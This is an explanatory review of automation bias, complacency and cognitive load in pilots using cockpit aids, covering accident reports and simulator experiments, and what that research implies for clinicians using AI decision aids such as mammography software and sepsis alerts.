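# Automation bias and cognitive load from decision aids: cockpit evidence and what it implies for clinical AI

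## What automation bias, complacency and cognitive load mean

Automation bias means using a computer's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Psychologists described it in pilots in the 1990s, and researchers now look for it in doctors who use artificial intelligence (AI).

In a flight simulator experiment that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) report in *Automation bias*, pilots shut down an engine after a message said it was on fire, even though the engine's own instruments read normal. Similarly, a radiologist might pass a woman's mammograms as normal when she has cancer but detection software has left them unmarked. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied such mammograms in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*.

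The pilot's instrument panel showed evidence against the warning. It is much less clear whether the radiologist would have found the cancer without the software, since some cancers barely show on film. Much of the research is designed to resolve that kind of doubt.

### Alerting and recommending

A decision aid is a system that alerts a person to something, or recommends what to conclude or do, and leaves the decision to the person. An autopilot is automation but not a decision aid, because it flies the aircraft itself. An alert might be a fire bell, a mark on a mammogram, or an alarm for a patient who may be developing sepsis. A recommendation goes further and supplies the conclusion, such as "shut down the left engine" or "probably malignant". Many aids do both. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a simulated flying task in which students had an aid that notified them of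 events and told them how to respond.

A recommending aid fails by giving a wrong answer, while an alerting aid can fail by missing a problem or by sounding when there isn't one. Designers can make either of an alerting aid's failures rarer by moving the alert threshold, but the other then becomes more common. Makers of mammography software have generally accepted many false marks so that the software misses few cancers.

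In practice, users don't always keep alerts and recommendations separate. Older mammography software was meant only to alert, and its label warned readers not to dismiss a finding just because the software had not marked it. Yet *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes readers who had already noticed an ambiguous spot, saw that the software had not marked it, and took this as a reason not to recall the patient. This inference can be reasonable, because if most marks are false, a missing mark carries more information than a mark does. But the designers never intended a missing mark to be used as a recommendation.

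### Two errors, and two names for what lies behind them

An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the aid did not flag it. A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice despite available contrary evidence. The pilot with the false fire warning made a commission error. The radiologist may have made an omission error, but a cancer that the radiologist would have missed without the aid does not count. Commission errors also happen in mammography, when a reader calls a healthy woman back for further tests because of a false mark from the aid.

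Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than is needed, so that its failures are noticed late or not at all. It can occur even with an autopilot that gives no advice, whereas automation bias is a fault in decision-making. Omission errors, in which a person misses a problem that the aid did not flag, involve both. A radiologist who skims the films the software left unmarked is monitoring the software too little and also treating the absence of marks as a substitute for searching the films.

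For years researchers treated complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both sets of experiments and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Attention explains commission errors less well, since a person can look straight at the contrary evidence and still discount it.

Definitions of automation bias also differ from author to author. Mosier and colleagues wrote of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which describes how a person arrives at a decision. The handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues applies the term where people make more errors with a device than without it, which describes a result. In policy writing, *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a tendency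 to over-rely on an automated system, which makes it a fault by definition. A doctor who accepts an aid's answers without checking them, and is right more often than before, shows automation bias by the first definition but not by the second. The first is more useful for reading experiments because it allows harm to be measured rather than assumed.

The amount of harm depends partly on the aid's reliability (the share of cases in which it is right) and partly on verification (checking its output against independent information before acting on it).

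### Cognitive load

Cognitive load is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited attention and working memory (the small store that holds what they are currently thinking about). Aviation papers usually call it workload. Reducing it is a common reason for introducing a decision aid. For example, with software that lists a patient's abnormal results, a doctor doesn't have to hold twenty numbers in mind, and a display that shows a pilot where to steer saves some mental arithmetic.

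An aid does not remove all the work, though, because someone has to set it up, read its output and deal with its false alarms. Mammogram readers who use detection software have to examine every mark it makes as well as the films themselves, and Alberdi and colleagues note that they also spend effort trying to explain to themselves why the software marked one spot and not another. The main task does not necessarily feel easier either. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid rated the work as just as difficult as students without it did, and they performed no better on the manual tracking task they did at the same time.

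Checking a decision aid's output can take up the time the aid was meant to save. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor needs four minutes to read a scan and half a minute to read an AI report on it. Reading the report and then checking it against the whole scan takes four and a half minutes, so the aid saves time only if the doctor checks less than everything. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on the quality of healthcare, similarly notes that hospitals often adopt AI tools to reduce cognitive burden, and that clinicians may get that benefit by reviewing the output less carefully. Checking is sometimes much easier than doing the task unaided. For example, a rare diagnosis can be very hard to think of but easy to confirm with a single blood test once someone has named it.

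Cognitive load also affects how much people rely on automation. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, so the busiest people may check it least. Attentional tunnelling, which some papers call "cognitive tunnelling" or "cognitive capture", is a different problem in which a person focuses on one display or task for so long that they miss events elsewhere. An aid can therefore cause harm even when it is entirely correct.

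### How researchers measure over-reliance

Good decision aids rarely make mistakes, so researchers would have to observe a great many cases to see natural errors. Instead, they usually run a planted-error study, in which some of the aid's advice is deliberately wrong. They leave the contrary evidence in view and count how many people follow the wrong advice anyway. In a variant, they use real software and select cases on which it is known to have failed.

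That count alone is not enough to show that the aid did any harm. It has to be compared with unaided performance, meaning how well people do the task without the aid. In an example with invented numbers, three hospitals run the same test with 20 mammograms, each showing a cancer that the software left unmarked.

| Hospital | Cancers found by readers with the software | Cancers found by readers without it | Effect of the software on these films |
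|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 20 | 13 of 20 | Five more cancers missed |
| B | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | None |
| C | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 | Three more cancers found |

A researcher who has only the results with the software sees twelve missed cancers at each of the three hospitals, and might well report automation bias at all of them. Only hospital A has a problem. At hospital B the films were hard to read. Hospital C looks odd, but its result could happen if the software saved readers time on other films and they spent that time on these. Alberdi and colleagues had this difficulty with their unmarked mammograms, and had to recruit a second group to read the same films without the software.

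The unaided group also has to be comparable. Theirs came afterwards, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and some of the difference might be due to the readers themselves. In another design, every reader judges every case twice, once with the aid and once without, in random order and with a gap between sessions. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) used data of this kind in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*. They call a decision "aided" if the reader gets it right only with the software, and "hindered" if the reader gets it right only without it. The change in accuracy is the share of aided decisions minus the share of hindered ones. If each share is ten per cent, the average effect is zero, so the software would appear to make no difference in a trial that reports only averages, even though it changed a fifth of the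 decisions.

Long use of an aid may reduce a person's skill at working without it, which is called deskilling. If habitual users have lost skill in this way, their unaided baseline is lower than it used to be, and comparing their aided performance with that baseline overstates the aid's benefit.

An experiment on a decision aid is most informative when it includes correct advice, wrong advice and no advice, as *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* did with software that warns of prescribing errors. Let *r* be the aid's reliability, *g* the gain in accuracy from correct advice compared with none, and *l* the loss from wrong advice compared with none. The net effect on accuracy is *rg* − (1 − *r*)*l*. If the gain is 5 percentage points and the loss is 20, accuracy falls by 7.5 points in a laboratory test where half the advice is wrong, but rises by 3.75 points in a clinic where the same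 aid is right 95% of the time. A well-run study with planted errors can therefore show a large harm from an aid that would improve accuracy in ordinary use. Such a study measures *l*, and it is a mistake to read *l* as the net effect.

The formula is a simplification. It counts all errors as equally bad, although a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary follow-up appointment. It also treats *g* and *l* as fixed. In their chapter, Alberdi and colleagues review evidence that trust in an aid tends to drop sharply once people notice its mistakes, so people who meet an error in every second case will probably behave differently from people who meet one a month.

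Skitka held that commission errors are logically possible only with an aid present, and so compared the aided and unaided groups on omission errors alone. That was reasonable for a task in which the gauges gave a clear answer. In mammography, a reader may call back a healthy woman because of the same suspicious-looking spot with or without software, so the unaided rate of that mistake is worth knowing.

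Counting errors also doesn't explain how they came about. Skitka gives two accounts of the commission error: the person acts on the advice without looking for anything else, or sees the contrary evidence and gives it too little weight. Both lead to the same wrong action, but they seem to call for different remedies, since a prompt to check the gauges is little use to someone who has just checked them. To tell the two apart, researchers record what people checked before they decided, such as which test results a doctor opened on the screen. When everything is in view at once, they can use eye tracking, which records where a person looks with a camera. Neither method is conclusive, because although someone who never opened a result certainly did not use it, a person can look at a gauge without taking in the reading.

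### Under-reliance

The opposite mistake is under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), whose terms later authors adopted, call over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of automation "disuse". *Deciding with the machine*, an essay on nursing, describes a hospital scene for each. In the scene of disuse, a nurse gets the third sepsis alert of the night for patients who seem stable on examination and, after weeks of false alarms, dismisses it by reflex. In the scene of misuse, a novice puts off reporting a patient's slow decline because the system has flagged nothing. The first nurse may be right about that alert, but the reflex becomes harmful when an alert is true.

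An experiment that scores only responses to wrong advice can't detect under-reliance. A doctor who ignored the aid completely would make no commission errors and would look like the ideal user, despite getting no benefit from it. Tests of ways to reduce over-reliance need to count rejections of both good and bad advice, because a warning that makes doctors reject more bad advice may also make them reject more good advice.

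### From the cockpit to the clinic

There are reasons to expect the effects that researchers measured in cockpits to also appear when physicians use AI. Alberdi and colleagues point out that aviation monitoring and breast screening both require a person to find a target in a complex display, and that misses and false alarms have bad consequences in both. AHRQ describes clinicians as shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI output. Pilots went through a similar change as their aircraft became more automated.

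Skitka told the students that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments never were, so when the aid and a gauge disagreed, the right response was to follow the gauge. A radiologist can check the software's output only against images that are often ambiguous. This difference could matter a great deal, because a student who followed a wrong aid over a gauge ignored decisive evidence, while a radiologist who follows one on an unclear image may have weighed two uncertain sources and reached the wrong conclusion.

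## Complacency in pilots: from accident reports to measurement, 1972–2005

The idea of automation complacency came from accident investigations. In the best known of these accidents, the instruments clearly showed the problem, as the gauges did in Skitka's experiment, but nobody was looking at them.

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 from New York was preparing to land at Miami when the green light that should have confirmed the nose wheel was down failed to come on. The crew broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the Everglades. The captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot, and for about four minutes both pilots were busy with the light. The first officer had taken out its lens and jammed it while trying to put it back. The flight engineer went below the cockpit to look for the wheel. The aircraft descended in the dark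 without any of them noticing and hit the ground. Of the 176 people on board, 101 died.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, worked out the descent from the flight recorder. According to its *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973), the captain may have leaned on the control wheel as he turned to speak to the flight engineer. A force of 15 or 20 pounds would release the autopilot's altitude hold, and normally the only signs were a light going out and the letters "ALT" disappearing from the panels. One of the pilots then eased back the throttles, probably to lose speed, and the aircraft began to descend. A half-second chime sounded when it was 250 feet too low, but nobody on the cockpit recording mentioned it. An air traffic controller saw a reading of 900 feet on radar but knew such readings were sometimes wrong,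 and asked the crew only how things were coming along. Seven seconds before the crash, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude."

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blamed the crew's failure to monitor their instruments and their preoccupation with the light, without mentioning the autopilot. In its analysis, however, it argued that crews supervise the flight less as their equipment becomes more reliable, and noted testimony that pilots depended on the autopilot more than its designers had expected. The case is ambiguous evidence of complacency. The airline barred pilots from using the mode into which the autopilot had dropped, so this crew probably didn't know how light a push on the controls would change the aircraft's path. A burned-out bulb could also distract a crew flying by hand, although one of them would have had to keep hold of the controls.

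### A word for it

Billings and colleagues at NASA gave "complacency" an official definition in 1976, in their coding manual for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects pilots' own accounts of incidents. The manual, as quoted in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), defines complacency as "self-satisfaction" that may lead to a lack of vigilance, "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". This definition combines a feeling, a belief and a behaviour. Someone coding an incident report could see at most that the pilot had missed something, and had to infer the feeling and the belief.

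Earl Wiener, a psychologist who studied cockpits, questioned the term in a 1981 paper, *Complacency: Is the Term Useful for Air Safety?* He defined complacency as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". In his survey of 100 experienced airline captains, more than half called it a leading factor in accidents, which shows how common the belief was among pilots but not whether it was correct. Prinzel (2002) recounts in a NASA report, *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, that Wiener wanted research on complacency because the word appeared so often in accident analyses and because nobody could design countermeasures to something so poorly understood.

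Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explained the same failures without reference to self-satisfaction. On her account, even a conscientious operator who is suspicious of the machine can miss a failure. Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who wrote mostly about industrial plants, argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But vigilance experiments had already found that even a motivated person cannot keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. The operator also gets out of practice and then has to perform the task in abnormal conditions. And if designers chose a computer because it makes better decisions than a person can, it is hard to see how a person can check those decisions.

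### The Royal Majesty

In June 1995, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* gave an extreme example of the kind of monitoring that worried Bainbridge. Sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, the ship ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

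The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the ship's navigation error to a loose cable. About 52 minutes after departure, the satellite positioning (GPS) receiver lost contact with its antenna and switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from speed and heading alone. It gave a series of chirps lasting one second in all and showed the small letters "DR" and "SOL" on its screen, which was in the chart room behind the main console. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to detect the change, so it kept steering by the estimated position, without correcting for wind or current, and the ship drifted west for about 34 hours before the crew found out.

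The officers still plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver. They also relied on an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning. Once the GPS receiver was dead reckoning too, from the same speed and heading instruments, the two positions agreed almost exactly and the alarm could not go off. A second receiver, which used radio stations on land, showed the right position when the ship grounded. Two officers testified that they had looked at it occasionally. The NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately compared the two receivers, and without an independent source the hourly plots could not verify the ship's position.

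On the last evening, the officers had plenty of other evidence about the ship's position. The chief officer picked up a buoy on radar about when he expected the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and assumed it was that buoy without seeing it. The buoy on radar probably marked a wreck. The second officer, who relieved him, never found the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts then reported red lights that should not have been visible from the traffic lanes, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. The NTSB described the officers as "sailing the map display". By then the failure was not only one of monitoring, because the second officer had received contrary evidence and trusted the display over it.

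The *Royal Majesty* and Flight 401 accidents show that people can fail to monitor automation, with terrible results, but not that the automation made them worse at noticing problems. To test that, researchers needed an experiment comparing performance with and without the automation.

### An experiment that found almost nothing

One of the first experiments had a disappointing result. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 students monitor a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students' main task was to spot any two on the same path at the same altitude. Half the students had an aid that alerted them to such pairs. It caught 22 of the 24 pairs and was designed to miss the other two, one early in the session and one near the end. The researchers expected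 the aided students to rely on the aid and stop searching, and therefore to do worse than the unaided students on those two pairs, especially the later one.

Students with the aid detected 35 of the 40 pairs it missed, and students without it detected 36 of 40. The aided students took longer to detect the first pair the aid missed, at about 28 seconds against 14, but for the last one the times were 26 and 24 seconds, a difference well within chance. The aid did help with the pairs it flagged. Students who had it needed under 7 seconds to locate one, whereas the unaided students' average detection time rose from about 20 seconds in the first hour to 30 in the second.

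Thackray and Touchstone suspected that their instructions were part of the reason. They had told the aided students that backing up the computer was an important part of their job, and the students seem to have taken this seriously, rating their own effort and attentiveness about the same as the unaided group did. Another likely reason is that the aided students still had to scan the labels that showed the altitudes, because both groups also had to watch for altitude readings that had turned into three Xs, which the aid did not flag. Noticing the Xs is easier than comparing altitudes, so this can't be the whole explanation. With only two failures per student, the experiment could have detected only a fairly large effect.

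Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist then at the Catholic University of America, and two colleagues had a different explanation. As Prinzel summarises it, they thought the session was too short and, more importantly, that the students had only one task. Pilots' reports of complacency mostly came from situations where they had several things to do at once.

### Steady and varying reliability

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) therefore gave people three tasks in a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. The two experiments had 40 participants in total, who worked for four half-hour sessions. Parasuraman and colleagues had already described the first experiment, with 24 adults, in their 1992 report.

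Participants always did two of the tasks manually. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and they pumped fuel between tanks to hold the main ones at a set level. The third task was to monitor four gauges, which the computer mostly did for them. Every ten minutes there were 16 malfunctions, each of which shifted one gauge's pointer away from its normal centre. When the automation detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the pointer returned to normal within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

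The groups differed only in how reliable the automation was. In every ten-minute block, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for one group and 9 (56.25%) for another. For the remaining group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers took an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer and predicted that if reliability stayed constant, people would decide early how good the automation was and not reconsider.

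Performance did not differ significantly between the steady and varying conditions in the first ten minutes, but it did in every later block. Overall, participants with varying automation detected 82% of the malfunctions that the automation missed, compared with 33% for those with steady automation. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off without warning. The steady group improved but still did not catch up, even though the "OK" light was by then wrong every time.

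The two levels of steady automation produced about the same detection rate, which surprised the researchers. One would expect people to watch a machine more closely if it misses seven of every sixteen malfunctions than if it misses two. If the automation catches a share *r* of the malfunctions and the person detects a share *d* of the rest, together they catch *r* + (1 − *r*)*d*. The table applies this formula to the averages, using 33% for both steady groups.

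| Automation | Caught by the automation | Share of the rest caught by the person | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, high reliability | 87.5% | 33% | 92% |
| Steady, low reliability | 56% | 33% | 71% |
| Varying | 72% on average | 82% | 95% |

An erratic machine with a watchful person therefore slightly outperformed a much more reliable machine with an inattentive person. If people had watched the reliable machine as closely as the erratic one, person and machine together would have caught about 98%.

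Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out several simpler explanations for the gap between the groups. Both groups had detected malfunctions about equally well in practice, when they did everything by hand, so the steady group was capable of the task. Reaction times did not differ, so the varying group had not gained accuracy by responding more slowly. The 33% is hard to interpret by itself, because the experimenters told participants to focus on the other two tasks, since the gauges were automated, while still supervising the automation. Someone who then neglected the gauges was partly following instructions. But both groups got the same instructions, so these cannot explain the difference between them.

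In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch. Their detection was nearly perfect whether the automation's reliability was steady or varied. This fits the 1989 result and is probably the most useful finding of the set, because it means that automation, even with steady reliability, did not produce complacency unless people also had something else to do.

In another experiment from the same group, May, Molloy and Parasuraman tested a wider range of reliability and found that detection fell as reliability rose, although people monitored poorly even when reliability was low.

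### When the automation fails once

Even the better automation in the 1993 experiment failed about every five minutes, which no airline would accept. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. One group did all three flight tasks, another only watched the gauges, and a third did a much simpler visual vigilance task.

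Participants with all three tasks were worse at detecting the single failure than at detecting a malfunction when they controlled the gauges themselves. They were also more likely to catch it in the first ten minutes of the session than in the last ten. Participants who only watched the gauges caught it equally often early and late. But in the simple vigilance task, where people had nothing else to do, detection got worse with time, much as Bainbridge would have predicted.

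In its report on the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*, the NTSB cited the 1993 experiment as evidence that people are poor monitors of automation. The experiment found this in people who were busy with other tasks, but the officers on the bridge were not especially busy. The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that operators with little to do might fail to monitor it. A long, quiet watch looks more like the vigilance task, so people may neglect monitoring either because other work distracts them or because the watch is tedious. Flight 401 was plainly a case of distraction, since its crew were occupied with a jammed light.

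### Pilots, controllers and attempted fixes

Most participants in these experiments were not pilots, but Parasuraman and his colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the work with pilots. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) also found it in general aviation pilots qualified to fly on instruments. A 2010 review of this work, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

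To test whether people missed the malfunctions because the gauges were off to one side, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the automated task to the middle of the screen. Prinzel reports that this made no difference: participants still monitored badly when reliability was steady at 87.5%, and well when it varied. In the same year, Duley and colleagues superimposed the gauges on the joystick task, so that anyone following the target also had the gauges in view, but complacency persisted. Singh and colleagues also gave people an hour of training on the tasks beforehand, which did not remove the effect either.

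The superimposed display is the most informative of these attempts. If people overlook a pointer right in front of them, the problem cannot be only where they look, and designers cannot fix it just by moving the gauge.

Where people look still matters, though. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, recorded the eye movements of experienced air traffic controllers working with simulated traffic. Pilots chose their own routes, which makes it harder to foresee conflicts, where aircraft are on course to come too close. When an aid that warned of conflicts was reliable, the controllers performed better with it and had a lower mental workload. When it missed a conflict, they were less likely to detect that conflict than when they worked without the aid. The controllers who missed it had looked at the radar display less.

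This was close to the comparison that Thackray and Touchstone had tried to make, but it used professionals instead of students and had the opposite result. The aid both helped and harmed, so its net effect would depend on how often it fails in service.

### Attention and stated trust

Together, the experiments suggest that complacency is a shift of attention from whatever the automation seems to be handling to competing tasks. This shift is not necessarily a mistake, since it may be sensible to check a system rarely if it rarely fails.

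In 1993, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the steady and varying groups in tracking or fuel management, which does not fit this account well. If the steady group had shifted attention from the gauges to the manual tasks, it should have done better on at least one of them. The extra attention may have been too little to affect those scores, or the participants may not have used it for anything in particular. The case for the shift therefore depends mainly on the contrast between one task and three, and on the controllers' eye movements.

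Researchers have found only weak signs that the people who say they trust automation most monitor it worst. We would expect a stronger link if complacency were mainly an attitude, which was the older idea. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a questionnaire to measure a person's "complacency potential" from their attitudes to automation. According to Prinzel, they found that scores on it, together with how energetic people felt, were modestly related to poor monitoring. The attitude theory also doesn't easily explain why participants whose automation missed nearly half of all malfunctions watched it no better than the others did, since they had little reason to trust it.

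Trust is more clearly linked to the choice to use automation. Prinzel reviews experiments by Lee and Moray in which operators could switch between automatic and manual control. Their choices depended on their trust in the automation relative to their confidence in their own ability, with large differences between individuals. Trust fell after a malfunction and recovered if no more followed. Riley found that trust alone did not predict use, because workload and skill also mattered. But people can use automation and still monitor it, so these results provide little direct evidence about monitoring.

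In Prinzel's own experiment, people who were more confident in their ability to monitor were less prone to complacency. But they were less flexible in using the automation to manage their workload and more prone to other lapses of awareness, a category that includes daydreaming and fixation on a single task.

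## Head-up guidance, GPS maps and terrain displays: what pilots stopped noticing, 1980–2017

In the complacency experiments, automation took over a task and people stopped watching it closely. Engineers were also giving pilots new displays that showed where the aircraft was, where the ground was or which way to steer, and left the flying to the pilot. It is hard to be complacent about a task one is doing by hand. But pilots had to look at the displays, and researchers began to ask what pilots stopped seeing while they did so.

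A head-up display is a sheet of glass in front of the windscreen that shows speed, altitude and other readings, so the pilot can read them without looking down. Its optics usually make the symbols appear far away, so the pilot doesn't have to refocus either. A GPS moving map shows the aircraft's position on a chart that scrolls as the aircraft moves, often with the planned route as a magenta line. A coloured terrain map shades the ground by its height relative to the aircraft. Synthetic vision is a computer-drawn picture of the terrain ahead, roughly as it would look on a clear day. A "highway in the sky", which some papers call a tunnel, shows the path to fly as a row of boxes receding into the distance, which the pilot flies through to stay on course.

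Of these, only the highway is clearly a decision aid, because it recommends a path. A map just gives information, although a pilot who follows the magenta line without looking at anything else treats it as a recommendation.

### What the displays improved

The highway makes accurate flying much easier. In a 2007 simulator experiment reported in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, Iani and Wickens had 40 pilots fly curved approaches to an airport in poor visibility. Half had a highway, and the other half got identical guidance as written headings and altitudes. Pilots with the highway strayed from the path by 15 metres on average, compared with 203 metres for the others.

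Head-up displays also help, though less dramatically. Wickens and Ververs (1998), in *Allocation of Attention With Head-Up Displays*, cite several earlier experiments in which pilots using one held their flight path better and were quicker to spot things they expected, such as the runway on an approach. They then ran two experiments on cruising flight, where a pilot has to keep looking for other aircraft. In the first, 20 pilots spotted other aircraft better when the display's symbols overlaid the outside view, but noticed instrument changes better when the symbols were lower down, probably because the dark background made them easier to read. In the second, with contrast equal in both positions, pilots noticed both better with the head-up display. Pilots controlled the aircraft equally well either way.

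The evidence that moving maps improve flying is weaker. They reached airliners in the early 1980s and combined the route, weather radar and compass on one screen. The aviation journalist David Learmount recalls that this looked like a huge improvement. *Effects of a Moving Map Display on Pilot Performance on Instrument Approach*, a 1994 simulator test, compared paper charts with three electronic formats and found no significant difference in performance. Pilots still strongly preferred the format that showed their own position.

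Pilots who used moving maps every day were more positive. In the Capstone programme, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put GPS units and moving maps into about 150 small aircraft around Bethel, Alaska. The maps could also show terrain, weather and any nearby aircraft with the same equipment. Williams, Yost and colleagues (2002) interviewed 41 of the pilots for *Assessment of Advanced Cockpit Displays for General Aviation Aircraft*. The pilots said the map helped them find unfamiliar runways and tell apart mountain passes that look alike from the air. Nearly half said the traffic display was most useful for keeping their distance from other aircraft while they circled in marginal weather, waiting to land. One said the equipment had essentially saved the life of his roommate, who lost sight of everything in a whiteout and got through a pass by keeping to the yellow area on the terrain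 map.

### Terrain maps and terrain warnings

The roommate was at risk of controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground without realising how close it is. *Terrain Display Alternatives*, the Volpe Center's summary of experiments for the FAA, reports that such accidents made up 32% of US general aviation accidents in instrument weather from 1983 to 1994. (General aviation is civil flying other than by airlines, and instrument weather is too poor for pilots to fly by looking outside.) *Moving Map Navigation*, an article in the magazine Plane & Pilot, says moving maps were central to eliminating these accidents but offers no data.

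Airliners began to get a terrain map and an improved terrain warning in the same equipment in the late 1990s, so we can't tell which of them was responsible for a later fall in accidents. The map shows the ground all the time, but the pilot has to notice that some of it is too high. The warning system compares the aircraft's position with stored terrain data and alerts the pilot when the aircraft is getting too close to the ground.

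The Volpe researchers tested terrain maps in a flight simulator with general aviation pilots qualified to fly on instruments. When the screen showed only terrain, pilots became more aware of the terrain but not enough to take corrective action. When it showed terrain and navigation information together, they failed to detect the dangerous terrain. With a visual alert added in the final experiment, pilots could interpret the map equally well whether it was sparse or crowded. The Volpe Center concluded that terrain maps help pilots avoid terrain if the maps come with an alerting system.

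This is good evidence that a terrain map alone is not enough, and that pilots can use one after a warning. It is weaker evidence that the map adds much to the warning, because the final experiment compared different maps, all shown with the alert, and did not test the alert without a map. Pilots' preferences are a poor guide to a map's usefulness, because in another Volpe experiment they preferred the more crowded maps, despite findings that people may recognise obstacles better on simpler ones.

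### Attentional tunnelling

In 1980, Fischer, Haines and Price reported an experiment in which pilots were more likely to overlook an unexpected obstruction on the runway when they flew with a head-up display than without one. This was surprising because head-up displays are meant partly to keep pilots' eyes on the view outside. Later researchers traced work on attentional tunnelling back to this experiment.

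*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) points out that the 1980 result came with no statistical test and so could have been chance, which makes it less solid than its reputation. But the paper also cites a later pooled analysis by Fadden, Wickens and Ververs, which confirmed that pilots with head-up displays miss more very rare events, even though the displays help with most tasks.

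Other experiments in the 1990s gave similar results. Wickens and Long found that pilots responded more slowly to a wide-body jet taxiing unexpectedly onto their runway when the flight symbols were head-up than when similar symbols were on the panel below. Larish and Wickens found that a head-up display narrowed pilots' attention to its symbols when their workload was particularly high, and suggested that this was why they neglected a wind shear alert. Wickens and Ververs describe a military accident in which a pilot did not see a barrier on the runway. The investigators thought the pilot had probably fixated on a head-up display that was too bright and had too many symbols.

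Clutter from the symbols is a simpler explanation for some of this. In Wickens and Ververs's second experiment, extra information on the display made pilots worse at noticing both aircraft and instrument changes, although dimming the extra symbols reduced the harm for aircraft. But clutter can't easily explain their first experiment, in which pilots detected aircraft better with the head-up display than with the symbols lower down, even though every aircraft first appeared directly behind the head-up symbols. Unlike the pilots in the 1980 experiment, these pilots knew aircraft would appear and had a button to press when they saw one. A head-up display therefore seems to help pilots see things they are looking for, but may make unexpected things harder to notice.

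### Twenty-six simulator studies

A pilot who has found a truck on the runway is less surprised by the next one, so experiments on unexpected events often yield only one observation per pilot, which is too few for firm conclusions. Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, addressed this by pooling 26 studies, nearly all in simulators, that recorded how often pilots missed something.

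The analysis included only studies in which nobody had told the pilots what might happen, and only events with a clear beginning, such as a warning light coming on, an aircraft appearing on the runway or air traffic control giving a mistaken instruction. The pooled miss rate was the total number of misses divided by the total number of events. If pilots missed 1 of 5 events in one study and 30 of 50 in another, the pooled rate would be 31 of 55.

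Overall, pilots missed 32% of the events, all of which they could have detected by looking in the right place and expecting something. They missed events more often with some displays than without them.

| Display | Events | Missed with the display | Missed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway in the sky | Outside the window | 45% | 22% |
| Head-up display | All | 39% | 31% |
| Head-up display | Outside the window | 36% | 27% |
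| Head-up display | Inside the cockpit | 46% | 51% (within chance) |
| Picture of the route | Mistaken instructions | 64% | 65% (within chance) |

The highway display had by far the largest effect of these displays. In all the highway studies, it was on the instrument panel, so a pilot who looked at it was not looking out of the window. A picture of the route, such as an electronic map of the airport's taxiways, made no overall difference to whether pilots caught a mistaken instruction. It may have helped with subtler mistakes, such as an instruction to turn onto an occupied taxiway. Pilots missed 75% of these mistakes with the picture and 86% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

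How pilots received the instruction mattered more than whether they had a picture. They missed 69% of mistaken instructions sent only as on-screen text, compared with 38% of those given in both text and speech. So new cockpit equipment can make pilots miss more errors without drawing their eyes away from anything. Perhaps people question written instructions less than spoken ones, or take in less of what they read.

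The pooled head-up result doesn't fit the 1980 finding as well as the table suggests. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, by Wickens and colleagues, pooled 25 studies and separated the first surprise each pilot met from later ones. For later events, pilots missed 40% with a head-up display and 28% without it. For the first event, where tunnelling ought to be worst, they missed 37% with the display and 48% without it, though this difference could be chance. The researchers suggest that the rate without a head-up display was higher because several of those studies used a highway display instead, which would have raised the number of misses. That is plausible, but it means we can't use the analysis to determine what a head-up display does when the event is a complete surprise.

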